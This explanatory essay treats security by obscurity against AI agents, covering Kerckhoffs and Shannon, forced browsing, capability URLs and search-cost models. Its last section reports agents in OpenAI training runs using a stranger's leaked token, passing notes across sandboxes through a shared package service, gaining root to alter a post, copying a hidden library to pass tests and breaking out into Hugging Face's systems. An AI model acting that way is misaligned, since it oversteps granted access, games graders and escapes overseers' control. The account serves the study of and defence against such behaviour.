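# Security by obscurity against persistent AI agents

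## What does it mean to protect something by hiding it?

Security by obscurity means protecting something by keeping others from knowing where it is or how it works. A spare key under a flowerpot is a household example. On a computer, it may be a password in a file that nobody has a reason to open, or a web page that no other page links to. Writers on secrecy have distrusted the practice since at least the nineteenth century, but people still use it because it takes little effort and most passers-by don't search for what is hidden. How well it works depends on who is looking, and on computers that may now be an AI agent.

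An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or opening a page, and reading the result. The model only produces text. A program around it supplies the goal and a list of possible actions, carries out the action the model writes down, and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing the next one. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website shows the wrong stock figures. The model writes a command to list the files in a folder, and the program runs it and returns forty file names. The model opens a likely one, finds a reference to a second file, and tries to open that too. If the computer denies access, the model reads the refusal as text and takes it into account when choosing its next action. The loop stops when the model writes that the job is finished or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money.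 Until then, the agent can open anything the program has permission to open, including files nobody had in mind when setting the task.

Suppose an online tea shop with an owner and two employees has three weak spots. First, a freelancer who moved the site to a new server left a compressed copy of the customer database in a public folder. The file is named backup-old.zip, and no page links to it. Second, the staff's phone app sends refunds through an endpoint, an address where the server accepts requests from programs. The shop's documentation omits this endpoint, and the server pays out on any well-formed request without checking who sent it. Third, an old script that used to copy stock counts from the warehouse still contains a token for the shop's hosting account. A token is a kind of credential, meaning a password, key or similar string that a system accepts as proof of permission. The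 script only needed to change one table of stock counts, but its token gives control of the whole account, including the power to delete everything in it.

### Four kinds of hiding

Only its placement protects the token, which sits in readable text in a file whose name does not indicate that it is there. The method is ancient. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), a French treatise on army ciphers, Kerckhoffs recalled letters that messengers carried between the soles of their shoes and messages that women wore in their earrings.

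An administrator can also keep a service running but move it to an obscure path or port. A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer an incoming connection is for. Remote logins normally use port 22, and some administrators pick a high, arbitrary number instead. Others change the login page's path from "admin" to something hard to guess. Anyone who tries the right port or path reaches the same login as before.

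The backup is an unlinked resource, which is a page, file or service that anyone with the address can access but no public page links to. It has an ordinary file name. People don't see it because they move around a website by clicking links. The undocumented refund endpoint is hidden from programmers in a similar way, because they find endpoints by reading documentation.

The remaining kind of hiding disguises the data's form. A teacher might store the answers to a quiz in Base64, a public rule for rewriting any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, or scramble them with a key that sits in a program stored beside the file. A student who opens the file by accident sees only gibberish. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this sort of protection, which fails once somebody knows the algorithm or the key. The scrambled file would be properly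 encrypted if its key were kept in a separate, well-guarded place.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, separated "concealment systems", such as invisible ink or a message inside an innocent text, from "true" secrecy systems, where the enemy can see that there is a message but cannot read it. He left concealment out of his theory because he considered it "primarily a psychological problem". That description fits the backup and the token, because nothing stops a person from opening either one, and their safety depends on a guess about what people will think to try.

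### What access control does instead

Access control is a check at the resource itself of whether the requester is allowed to have it. One way to tell it from hiding is to imagine giving a stranger a file's exact address. If the stranger can then get the file, only obscurity was protecting it, but if the server requires proof of permission and refuses the stranger, the file has access control.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of how to build such checks. It proposes eight design principles, which teachers still use. For example, *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017), the slides of a university course in computer security, reproduces the original page. One principle, "complete mediation", requires a system to check every access to every object, even at unusual moments such as start-up, recovery and maintenance. The freelancer's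 move to a new server was one such moment.

Another principle, "fail-safe defaults", explains why mistakes in hiding last so long. Access should be denied by default and granted only as an exception. A programmer's error will then probably lock out someone who should have access, and that person will complain. If everything is open except what someone remembered to close, an error lets people in, and nobody notices in normal use. The tea shop's backup could stay open for years without any customer having trouble with the site.

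### Why a password is not obscurity

Passwords and hiding places both protect something only as long as others do not know them. Passwords are usually preferred because the owner has less to keep secret and can replace it more easily.

A password is a short string used only to control access. Its owner can pick it at random, so that knowing the shop, its staff and its software doesn't help anyone guess it, and can change it in a minute if it leaks. A location is harder to keep secret because people and programs use it to find things, so it ends up in server logs, browser histories and the freelancer's old email. If it leaks, the owner will probably never find out, and moving the thing breaks every program that relied on the old address. A design is harder still to keep secret, since every copy of the software contains it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed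 system secret, and wanted protection to rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard.

Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the general rule that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. But Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to their English reprint of Kerckhoffs, that readers often forget his requirement that users be able to change the key.

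Shannon measured a secret design and a secret key on the same scale. A codebreaker who does not know which of three types of cipher the enemy used can treat the choice of type as part of the key. If each type has *N* possible keys, keeping the design secret raises the number of possibilities from *N* to 3*N*. For a simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, *N* is 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶. In bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, the key contributes about 88 and the secret design about 1.6. (A large *N* does not guarantee security. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to identify the key of this cipher.) A secret design therefore adds some protection, but usually very little, and unlike the key, it is hard for the owner to change.

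By the same reasoning, a capability URL belongs in the same category as a password, even though it looks like a hidden page. It is a web address so random that knowing it serves as permission.

A strong secret can still be stored in an exposed place. The hosting token in the tea shop's script is too long and random to guess, but anyone who opens the script can read it, so the token is protected only as long as nobody opens the script. It also has more permissions than the script needs, which makes the problem worse. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is to give each user and program only the permissions its job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. If the token could only change stock counts, exposing it would do much less damage.

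### Where the principle comes from

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. He began with a distinction between a few people who exchange letters for a while and an army that needs one method for all its commanders, for an unlimited time. Almost any ingenious trick will do for the few people. Commanders in the field cannot change their conventions whenever they like, so Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. Three concern convenience: it must work over the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use. The other three concern security, and Kerckhoffs noted that experts disputed all of them:

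1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. Its users must be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.

The second of these is what people now call Kerckhoffs' principle. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system, such as its tables, code dictionaries or machines, and not the key. He was concerned less with traitors than with the number of people who held the secret. If too many did, any engagement in which one of them took part might expose the system, and he condemned the French army's code dictionary of the time on that ground alone. His historical survey includes a case from Napoleon's war in Spain, in which a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza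 and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He considered it essential that users be able to change keys, but warned against counting on them to do it during a long campaign. Similarly, the owner of the tea shop has never replaced the token in the stock script.

Shannon built the principle into his mathematics by assuming that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He expected readers to call this unrealistic, since codebreakers often do not know what system they face. He answered that the unknown design can be counted as part of the key. He also argued that the assumption is pessimistic, and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He left open how long that would take.

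Saltzer and Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers under the name "open design". Their principle goes further than a ban on relying on secrecy, since it begins "The design should not be secret." They argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that sceptical users can check whether it is good enough for their purpose, and that it is unrealistic to expect the design of a widely distributed system to stay secret. A footnote separates two claims that the slogan "no security through obscurity" combines. They wrote that it was generally accepted that protection must not depend on an attacker's ignorance, but not that the design must therefore be public. People used to military security were especially likely to reject the second claim, arguing that a secret design makes an attack harder and the attacker more likely to be caught.

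These authors agree only on the narrower claim that a designer should plan as if the attacker already knew the design, and make sure the system would survive that. An owner who does so can still keep the design secret without breaking the principle. Whether secrecy adds any protection is a separate question that is still disputed.

### Hidden pages on the web

Web programmers often violate this principle by showing links to administrator pages only to administrators and adding no other protection. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Failure to Restrict URL Access* (2007), part of a software security foundation's list of serious web risks, stated that the absence of a link is frequently a page's only protection, and that a "motivated, skilled, or just plain lucky" attacker may find the page anyway. Its examples include an attack on the 2007 Macworld conference, where the code that approved "Platinum" passes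 worth $1,700 ran in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

This attack is called forced browsing. OWASP's *Forced browsing* defines it as listing and fetching resources that an application does not refer to but that are still accessible, commonly old backups and configuration files. The attacker may do it by hand, changing a user name or a date in an address to see another person's calendar. A scanning tool can also request well-known file names one after another and record which requests return code 200, meaning the file exists. Such a tool would soon find a file named backup-old.zip.

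MITRE's *CWE-425* treats the same problem as an application flaw caused by a false assumption. Programmers assume that users can reach a resource only by a certain route through the site, so they check permission at certain points on that route and not at the resource. The tea shop's refund endpoint has this flaw, since its programmer assumed that only the staff's app would ever call it. One real case in the entry is a document-sharing tool that did not list the contents of hidden directories but still gave the files in them to anyone who requested them by name. The remedy is to check permission on every access to every restricted address, which is complete mediation again.

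Forced browsing belongs to a wider category of errors called "broken access control", which OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks first. OWASP found that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in that category. Forced browsing is only one of the 40, so the figure does not show how many sites rely on hidden pages.

Some site owners even publish a list of what they would like to hide. A file called robots.txt, at a fixed address on a website, contains the owner's requests to crawlers, the automated programs that search engines use to collect pages. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994, and *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) sets it out as an internet standard. It states, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Crawlers follow them voluntarily. *RFC 9309* also warns that listing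 a path in robots.txt exposes it to everyone, and tells owners who want to control access to use a real security measure, such as a password check by the server. A draft had recommended "a more valid" security measure, but "more" was removed because it could have suggested that robots.txt was itself a valid, if weaker, measure, according to a September 2022 message in the IETF's archive of final edits.

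Suppose the tea shop's owner worries that a search engine might list the backup, and uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay out of the backup's folder. Crawlers that obey robots.txt will skip the folder. But the file is public, so anyone can read the folder's address there and then needs only to guess the archive's name.

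## Why does hiding work against people, and what changes when the searcher is an agent?

Hiding works when finding something takes more steps, time or money than the searcher will spend before giving up. That limit is the searcher's search budget. An employee of the tea shop could find the hosting token by opening every file on the server, but that might take an afternoon, and nobody there has a reason to spend that long looking, so the employee would give up long before opening them all. An agent working on the same server may have a larger budget and may use less of it to check each file.

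### A model of search

Suppose someone is looking for a credential that could be in four kinds of place. The first is environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and one command lists them all. The second is configuration files, which hold a program's settings permanently. The third is version history, the record of every earlier state of a project's files, where a password can survive after somebody deletes it from the current copy. The fourth is a file with an odd name in an unrelated folder on another machine. The chance that place *i* holds the credential is *qᵢ*, and the effort of checking it is *cᵢ*, in minutes or any other unit. The numbers in this example are invented.

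| Place | Chance (*q*) | Cost (*c*) | *q*/*c* | Total cost so far | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 30% |
| Configuration files | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 70% |
| Version history | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | 7 | 90% |
| Remote odd path | 0.10 | 50 | 0.002 | 57 | 100% |

Searching in falling order of *q*/*c*, the chance of success per unit of effort, minimises the average effort. Suppose *i* and *j* are neighbours in the order. Checking *i* first wastes *cᵢ* whenever the credential is in *j*, which adds *qⱼcᵢ* to the average effort. Checking *j* first adds *qᵢcⱼ*. So *i* should come first if *qᵢcⱼ* is larger than *qⱼcᵢ*, or equivalently if *qᵢ*/*cᵢ* is larger than *qⱼ*/*cⱼ*. Swapping neighbours until no swap saves effort puts the whole list in falling order. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the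 rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by the mathematician Richard Bellman, and notes that it is equivalent to a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs.

The expected effort in this order is 0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.10 × 57 = 8.6. In the reverse order, it would be 55.3. The odd path accounts for 5.7 of the 8.6, although it has only a 10% chance of holding the credential.

A budget of 5 pays for the first two places, so it succeeds 70% of the time. The 2 units left over cannot pay for the version history. A budget of 7 succeeds 90% of the time and a budget of 57 always does. Hiding works in the remaining cases, where the budget runs out first. (With a fixed budget the *q*/*c* order is not always best, because a cheap place can use up money that a likelier but dearer one needs. Here it is.)

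Lidbetter shows that, if looking in the right place always finds the item, the hider can maximize the expected search effort by choosing a place at random, with probability proportional to the effort of searching it. The searcher then gains nothing by starting in one place over another. With the figures above, the credential would be in the odd path 50 times out of 57, and even the best searcher would need about 50.6 units of effort on average. People rarely hide credentials this way, because their own programs have to find them too. The tea shop's token, for example, is in the stock script because the script uses it.

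The model also assumes that a searcher who looks in the right place always finds the credential, but people skim. If *n* places are equally likely and a look at the right place succeeds with probability *d*, the best possible search takes *n*/*d* − (*n* − 1)/2 looks on average. For forty files, that is 20.5 looks when *d* is 1, and 60.5 when the searcher notices the credential only half the time. A failed look lowers the chance that the credential is in that file, but not to zero, so a careful searcher has to go back. Agents can avoid much of this by searching file contents with a command such as grep, which prints every line that matches a pattern, though it misses a password that doesn't fit the pattern.

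### Practical obscurity

The U.S. Supreme Court recognised the effort of searching as a protection in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group requested Charles Medico's rap sheet under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. A state crime commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime. The requesters asked only for matters of public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose in events that were already public. An appeals court largely agreed.

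The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It saw "a vast difference" between records that somebody might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that nobody would have needed the Act to get the information if it had been freely available. It added that computers kept the information until the subject turned 80, when the FBI discarded the rap sheet, whereas people would otherwise have forgotten it long before then. The opinion adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for what the rap sheets had and would lose if they were released.

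In the model's terms, the facts about Medico were spread over many places, each with a low *q* and a high *c*. Releasing the rap sheet would have put them all in one place with a *c* close to zero. But the ruling interprets only one exemption in one statute, and a footnote separates it from whether a person can sue for invasion of privacy and whether the Constitution protects such facts. It also left the courthouse files as open as before. The government may decline to search on other people's behalf, but the ruling doesn't stop a searcher who can do it with little effort.

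In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people who post under pseudonyms. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

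Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". They attribute the change to lower cost, since a skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues. The 67% figure probably overstates the danger to a careful person, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page have made little effort to stay anonymous. In a harder test, the agent was given 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged 9 of them correct, though they could not verify every match.

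### What an agent changes

An agent can change four terms in the model: the effort each look takes, the total effort available, the number of runs, and the searcher's knowledge of likely places.

The best evidence on cost comes from security testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that ARTEMIS, an agent system that looks for ways to break into a network, cost $18.21 an hour in one configuration and $59 in another. Both found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. Human penetration testers, who do the same work, earn an average of $125,034 a year in the United States, or about $60 an hour for a forty-hour week. The more expensive configuration saved almost nothing, but the cheaper one cost less than a third as much as a person. If the cheaper one checks as many places in an hour as a person does, every cost in the table is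 divided by 3.3. A searcher with a budget of 5 can then check the first three places and succeeds 90% of the time, up from 70%.

ARTEMIS also saves time by working in parallel. When a scan turns up something noteworthy, it starts another agent to examine that target in the background, and sometimes several of these agents work on different targets at once. A human tester mostly has to choose one lead and leave the others for later.

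Searching still uses up an agent's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes agents that explore a project's files with ordinary commands such as grep and find. The long listings that these commands return accumulate in the window and leave less room for the task. One remedy is to have a coordinating model direct the exploration without taking in the raw output itself.

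How long a person keeps searching depends on boredom, other work and the risk of embarrassment. For example, a colleague who sees them reading through payroll folders may ask why. How long an agent keeps searching depends mostly on the limit its operator sets, which normally covers the whole job, with no separate limit for searching. If an operator allows 200 steps for fixing the stock figures and the agent gets stuck after 20, it can use the other 180 to look for a way around the problem.

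Repeating a search helps even when a single run is unlikely to succeed. If each run finds the credential with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then *n* runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, that is about 95%. Few people would repeat a search 300 times after failing, but a company whose staff start sixty agent tasks a day reaches 300 runs in a working week. The tasks don't have to be about credentials, as long as each has a 1% chance of coming across the hidden one.

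The 95% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it rests on the strong assumption that runs are independent. Runs of the same model on the same system are likely to start with similar commands, so if one run misses a file, the next may well miss it too. If all 300 runs were identical, they would do no better than one. The odds may also differ between systems. If the credential is out of reach on half of them and each run has a 2% chance of finding it on the other half, the average is still 1% per run. But after 300 runs, agents will have found it on nearly all of the second half and none of the first, or about 50% overall.

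The last term is knowledge. A model trained on large amounts of public code and documentation can predict fairly well where programs keep their settings, so it starts with better estimates of *q* than most employees have. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), which used agents to classify material from software projects, gives a small example. One agent had to read the title of a proposed change from a large data file. It requested only the first matching line, because records of that type have just one title.

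### Why "exhaustive" overstates it

Agents usually search selectively, though one that finds something in an obscure place may seem to have looked everywhere. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, agents retrieved particular lines without reading whole files, and stopped once they had enough evidence. In *CodeScout* (2026), a method for training agents to find the code that a change will affect, the agent's instructions are to begin broadly, with keyword searches and a look at file names, then to follow the most promising leads, and to check a file's length before reading it. This is close to the *q*/*c* rule, because the agent takes quick looks first and longer ones only where the chances of finding something are good.

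An agent that searches in a good order can find what it needs within a few files. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) tested how well agents find relevant code. The first file that OpenAI's agent Codex named was correct 91% of the time, and one of its first three was correct 97% of the time, with no improvement when five files were counted. The code was ordinary and nobody had hidden it, so these figures are better evidence of how well agents order a search than of their chance of finding a secret.

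Agents also follow references from one file to another, which lets them open the second file without searching for it. This lowers the cost of checking a hiding place far more than a low hourly rate does. Suppose a configuration file in the example names the odd path as where a backup program writes its records. Checking the odd path now costs perhaps 1 instead of 50, so the agent checks it before the version history. The expected cost of the search falls from 8.6 to 3.5, and a search with a budget of 5 succeeds 80% of the time. The person who chose the path may not have known that the configuration file mentions it.

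tianpan.co's *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki*, a blog post, describes how this could happen inside a company. Its example is an endpoint much like the tea shop's, which can reissue refunds and has stayed safe for ten years at an address that no outsider would guess. Somebody connects an agent to the company's internal wiki to help new staff. Asked how refunds work, the agent combines an old diagram, a pasted chat log and a half-written incident report into a full description of the endpoint, with an example request. It never has to guess the address. The post is commentary, and its story is an illustration without a named company, but the mechanism needs nothing more than an agent that can read the documents.

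Agents can also fail to follow a chain of references. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* found that agents sometimes stopped at the line where a program calls a function and never reached the private code that implements it. A credential several references deep is therefore safer than one named directly in a configuration file, but how much safer depends on the agent.

### When guessing becomes hopeless

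A searcher with no references to follow can only guess addresses. Whether the searcher finds anything depends on how many addresses are possible, how many lead somewhere, and how fast the searcher can try them.

Georgiev and Shmatikov (2016), in *Gone in Six Characters*, measured all three for short links. A link shortener replaces a long web address with a short one that ends in a token, a string of a few letters and digits. Each character can take 62 values, so there are about 57 billion (62⁶) six-character tokens. Someone who shares a document through such a link may reasonably think nobody will guess it. Finding one particular token would take about 28 billion guesses on average. Georgiev and Shmatikov could sustain 2.6 guesses a second against the shortener bit.ly, and at that rate one machine would need roughly 350 years.

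A searcher who will accept any document has a much easier task. The researchers used 189 machines to try 100 million random six-character tokens, and 42% led to a real address, so a searcher needs only two or three guesses to find a working link. They estimated that renting enough computers to scan every bit.ly token, including the shorter and longer ones, would cost about $36,700. One weakness of hiding in a crowd is that the owner thinks about the chance that somebody will guess one particular link, while the searcher may not care whose link turns up.

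Some of the links led to files on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The long address behind each link contained an account number and a key, and until March 2016 anyone could use the two to build an address that listed everything the owner had shared under that key. Georgiev and Shmatikov started from 2,130 working links in the six-character sample and reached 227,276 files, including files that had no short link. They did not open the files, for ethical reasons. About 7% of the accounts had a folder that strangers could write to. Because OneDrive automatically copies changes to the owner's devices, an attacker could have used those folders to deliver malware.

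Google Maps used five-character tokens, so only about 916 million were possible. The researchers tried 64 million and found 24 million working links. Nearly a tenth of these gave directions between two places, often from a private home to a clinic or another sensitive destination. From one such link they worked out the name, address and age of a young woman who had shared directions to a family planning clinic.

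Google heard about the problem on 15 September 2015, and by 21 September its new map links had tokens of 11 or 12 characters. Microsoft replied that sharing through short links appeared to be "by design". It removed the option in March 2016, but said the report had played no part in the decision. Existing links remained open to scanning.

A few more characters make a link much harder to guess. Georgiev and Shmatikov calculated that with ten characters and the same number of working links, a searcher would need 35 million guesses to find one. At 2.6 guesses a second, one machine would need about five months per link, compared with about one second when links had six characters.

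Rate limits matter too, because they restrict how fast a searcher can guess. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) checked which of 63.17 billion possible phone numbers had WhatsApp accounts, a list slightly larger than the set of six-character tokens. The researchers used one university server and put 50,000 numbers in each query, so the whole list would fit in about 1.3 million queries. They encountered no rate limits, and WhatsApp did not ban their accounts.

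Long tokens don't help if they follow a pattern. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examined links that companies text to customers, which let anyone who has the link open the customer's data. At 13 services, the tokens were predictable enough that the researchers reached another customer's data by changing the token in a valid link by hand at most ten times.

The random UUID is at the other extreme. A UUID, or universally unique identifier, is a 128-bit number that programs use as a label. Version 4 fills 122 of those bits at random, which gives 2¹²², or about 5 × 10³⁶, possibilities. If a service had a billion working links that each contained a random UUID, and a searcher could try a billion addresses a second, finding the first link would still take about 170 billion years on average. Reducing the effort per look or running the search 300 times would make no practical difference, and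 an agent is no better at guessing random bits than any other program.

Two standards bodies disagree about whether a hard-to-guess UUID should be used to control access. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, from the web standards body W3C, recommends at least 120 bits of randomness and accepts a version 4 UUID. IETF's *RFC 9562*, the internet standard for UUIDs, forbids using them as "security capabilities", meaning identifiers that grant access to anyone who has them. It warns that someone may discover a pattern in the source of the random numbers. The prohibition covers every version, including older ones built partly from the time and a machine's network address, which are far easier to predict. For version 4, the disagreement is about whether to trust the random number generator. IETF recommends one designed for cryptography but doesn't require it, so an owner who wants the full 122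 bits of randomness has to check which generator the software uses.

### How an unguessable address leaks

A capability URL built on a good random number is safe from guessing, but someone can still read it. People use such addresses for password resets, private calendars and shared documents, because the recipient needs no account and can pass the link on. Passing it on also passes on the access. W3C points out that web software does not, in general, treat addresses as secrets, and lists many ways in which they escape:

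- A bystander can read the address bar during a presentation or over the user's shoulder.
- Server logs and browser histories record addresses, and some services copy the histories between devices.
- When a page loads an image or script from another site, or a visitor follows a link to one, the browser may report the page's own address in a header called Referer. Scripts from other companies that run inside the page can read the address directly.
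- Email providers can see links in the messages they carry, and link shorteners see the addresses that people shorten.
- A stray space can make a browser treat a pasted address as a search query and send it to a search engine.
- Some browsers send the addresses that people visit to a central server, to check them against known fraudulent sites.

Search engines and other crawlers can pick up web addresses from any of these sources and list the pages in their results. Georgiev and Shmatikov describe a similar case in which Google, between 2013 and 2015, indexed links that Uber passengers had used to share their expected arrival times, exposing exact home addresses. Uber responded by making the links expire after 48 hours.

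One safeguard W3C discusses is expiry. A password reset link that works for 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in last year's email, although an attacker who is already reading the messages could use it in time. An owner can also give each recipient a different address and cancel one without cutting off the others. A capability URL should not go through a shortener whose links are easier to guess than the original, because an attacker may then have to guess only six characters instead of a 122-bit address.

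Not everyone thought these safeguards were enough. The draft that W3C published in February 2014 said that capability URLs should not be the default choice, and warned that a leak is hard to detect because a stranger's request looks just like a legitimate one, except perhaps for the network address or browser it comes from. Mendelsohn (2014), in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, went further, writing that relying on a secret address was sometimes a reasonable gamble, but that encouraging the practice was a mistake because the web was not designed to keep addresses secret. W3C's current version is milder, saying that the recommended precautions will be adequate in many cases but that capability URLs will not be secure enough for some applications.

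Agents make this objection more serious because people give them text such as logs, browser histories and old email to read. tianpan.co calls a random UUID in a sharing link a "speed bump". That greatly understates the protection against a searcher that can only guess, but it is about right when the searcher can read a document containing the link. If the tea shop's owner emails the accountant a capability URL for the sales records, no agent will guess it, but an agent with permission to read the owner's mailbox can find it with one text search.

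## What do agents do when they get stuck?

An agent that can finish its task the ordinary way has little reason to look elsewhere. Agents usually search more widely when a step fails, perhaps because a file is missing or the task has no solution. A well-documented example appears in a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. The report mainly covers a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also traced similar behaviour back to May, when some of its agents needed a file they could not reach.

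### The missing protein file

OpenAI was training models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that fetched public packages.

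On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, with links to Google Drive that the agent couldn't open. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to trick Artifactory into fetching outside material. The trick failed, but the agent wrote a file to Artifactory in the process.

On 12 May, in another training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and that the two could communicate through Artifactory. It saved a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, includes a line from the agent's reasoning that shows it thought a reply was unlikely. But leaving a note took almost no effort, so it was still worth trying by the *q*/*c* rule.

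The next day, a different agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. This agent could use the internet through a controlled service, and it searched for the file by name, by digest, by protein sequence and in source code. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it can lead to a renamed copy. A protein sequence is a string of letters, and searching for one may turn up other collections that contain the same protein. Source code that uses a file often mentions where the file came from. An odd file name would have defeated only the search by name.

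All four searches failed. The agent then guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and searched that site. To look further, it used a Hugging Face user's access token that was already publicly exposed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent found the file. A conscientious research assistant would also have run the four searches, but most employers would object to an assistant using a stranger's token, however easy it was to find.

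The note of 12 May had a larger effect than its author expected. Other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like it and added their own, creating an improvised message board. They could use it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credentials for installing packages. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet through Artifactory.

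### What training rewarded

After the July incident, OpenAI searched the actions and written reasoning in millions of runs for similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment broadly and found that its browser ran with root privileges, meaning full control of the computer. It used those privileges to give itself the same control, then changed the time on the post and received a positive reward.

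Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw in the testing tool that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted that copy as its own work. Its reasoning included a brief doubt: "but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." This is reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The attempt scored well, so training reinforced the behaviour.

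If an agent probes its environment after a tool fails, finds a workaround and earns a reward, training can make both the probing and the workaround more likely. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. The agent mainly searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of the tools provided. This was especially common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing or broken.

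OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it has too many tasks to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. Deciding which shortcuts to punish is also hard. Most of the cheating in these training runs involved finding answers on public websites or in version history, yet checking version history before rewriting something from scratch is good practice for a programmer. OpenAI concedes that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

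OpenAI is the only source for this account of the training. The account shows that the reinforced probing and the model's later behavior occurred together, but not that one caused the other, and OpenAI says only that the probing "may have contributed". The company also calls the July incident an outlier, and an explanation based on unusual training runs conveniently supports that description. Still, reinforcement learning normally works this way, and OpenAI is describing a fault in its own training.

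### Tasks that no model had solved

The July agents were working on *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 security tasks built from real vulnerabilities in widely used software, including web browsers and the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent has to use a specified vulnerability to break into a program, then prove it did so by retrieving a flag, a hidden string that it should be able to read only after breaking in.

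OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July came from those 198. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Most of the activity came from a research model trained to be persistent, which OpenAI never intended to release.

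Agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a higher reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much text a model can write to itself while working on a problem. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Longer reasoning would have given an agent more chances to come across the board, even if its attitude to rules never changed. Agents may also have become more willing to break rules as the work dragged on. The figures don't separate these two explanations, though OpenAI describes some agents trying riskier methods over time.

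METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the link between cheating and impossible tasks. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents. They found that agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. For example, the agent that started the main July message board had worked out that its assigned bug could never reveal the flag, because the program discarded the bug's output. Its opening message asked for ideas. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that part of OpenAI's account.

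According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, even if the agent had obtained it another way.

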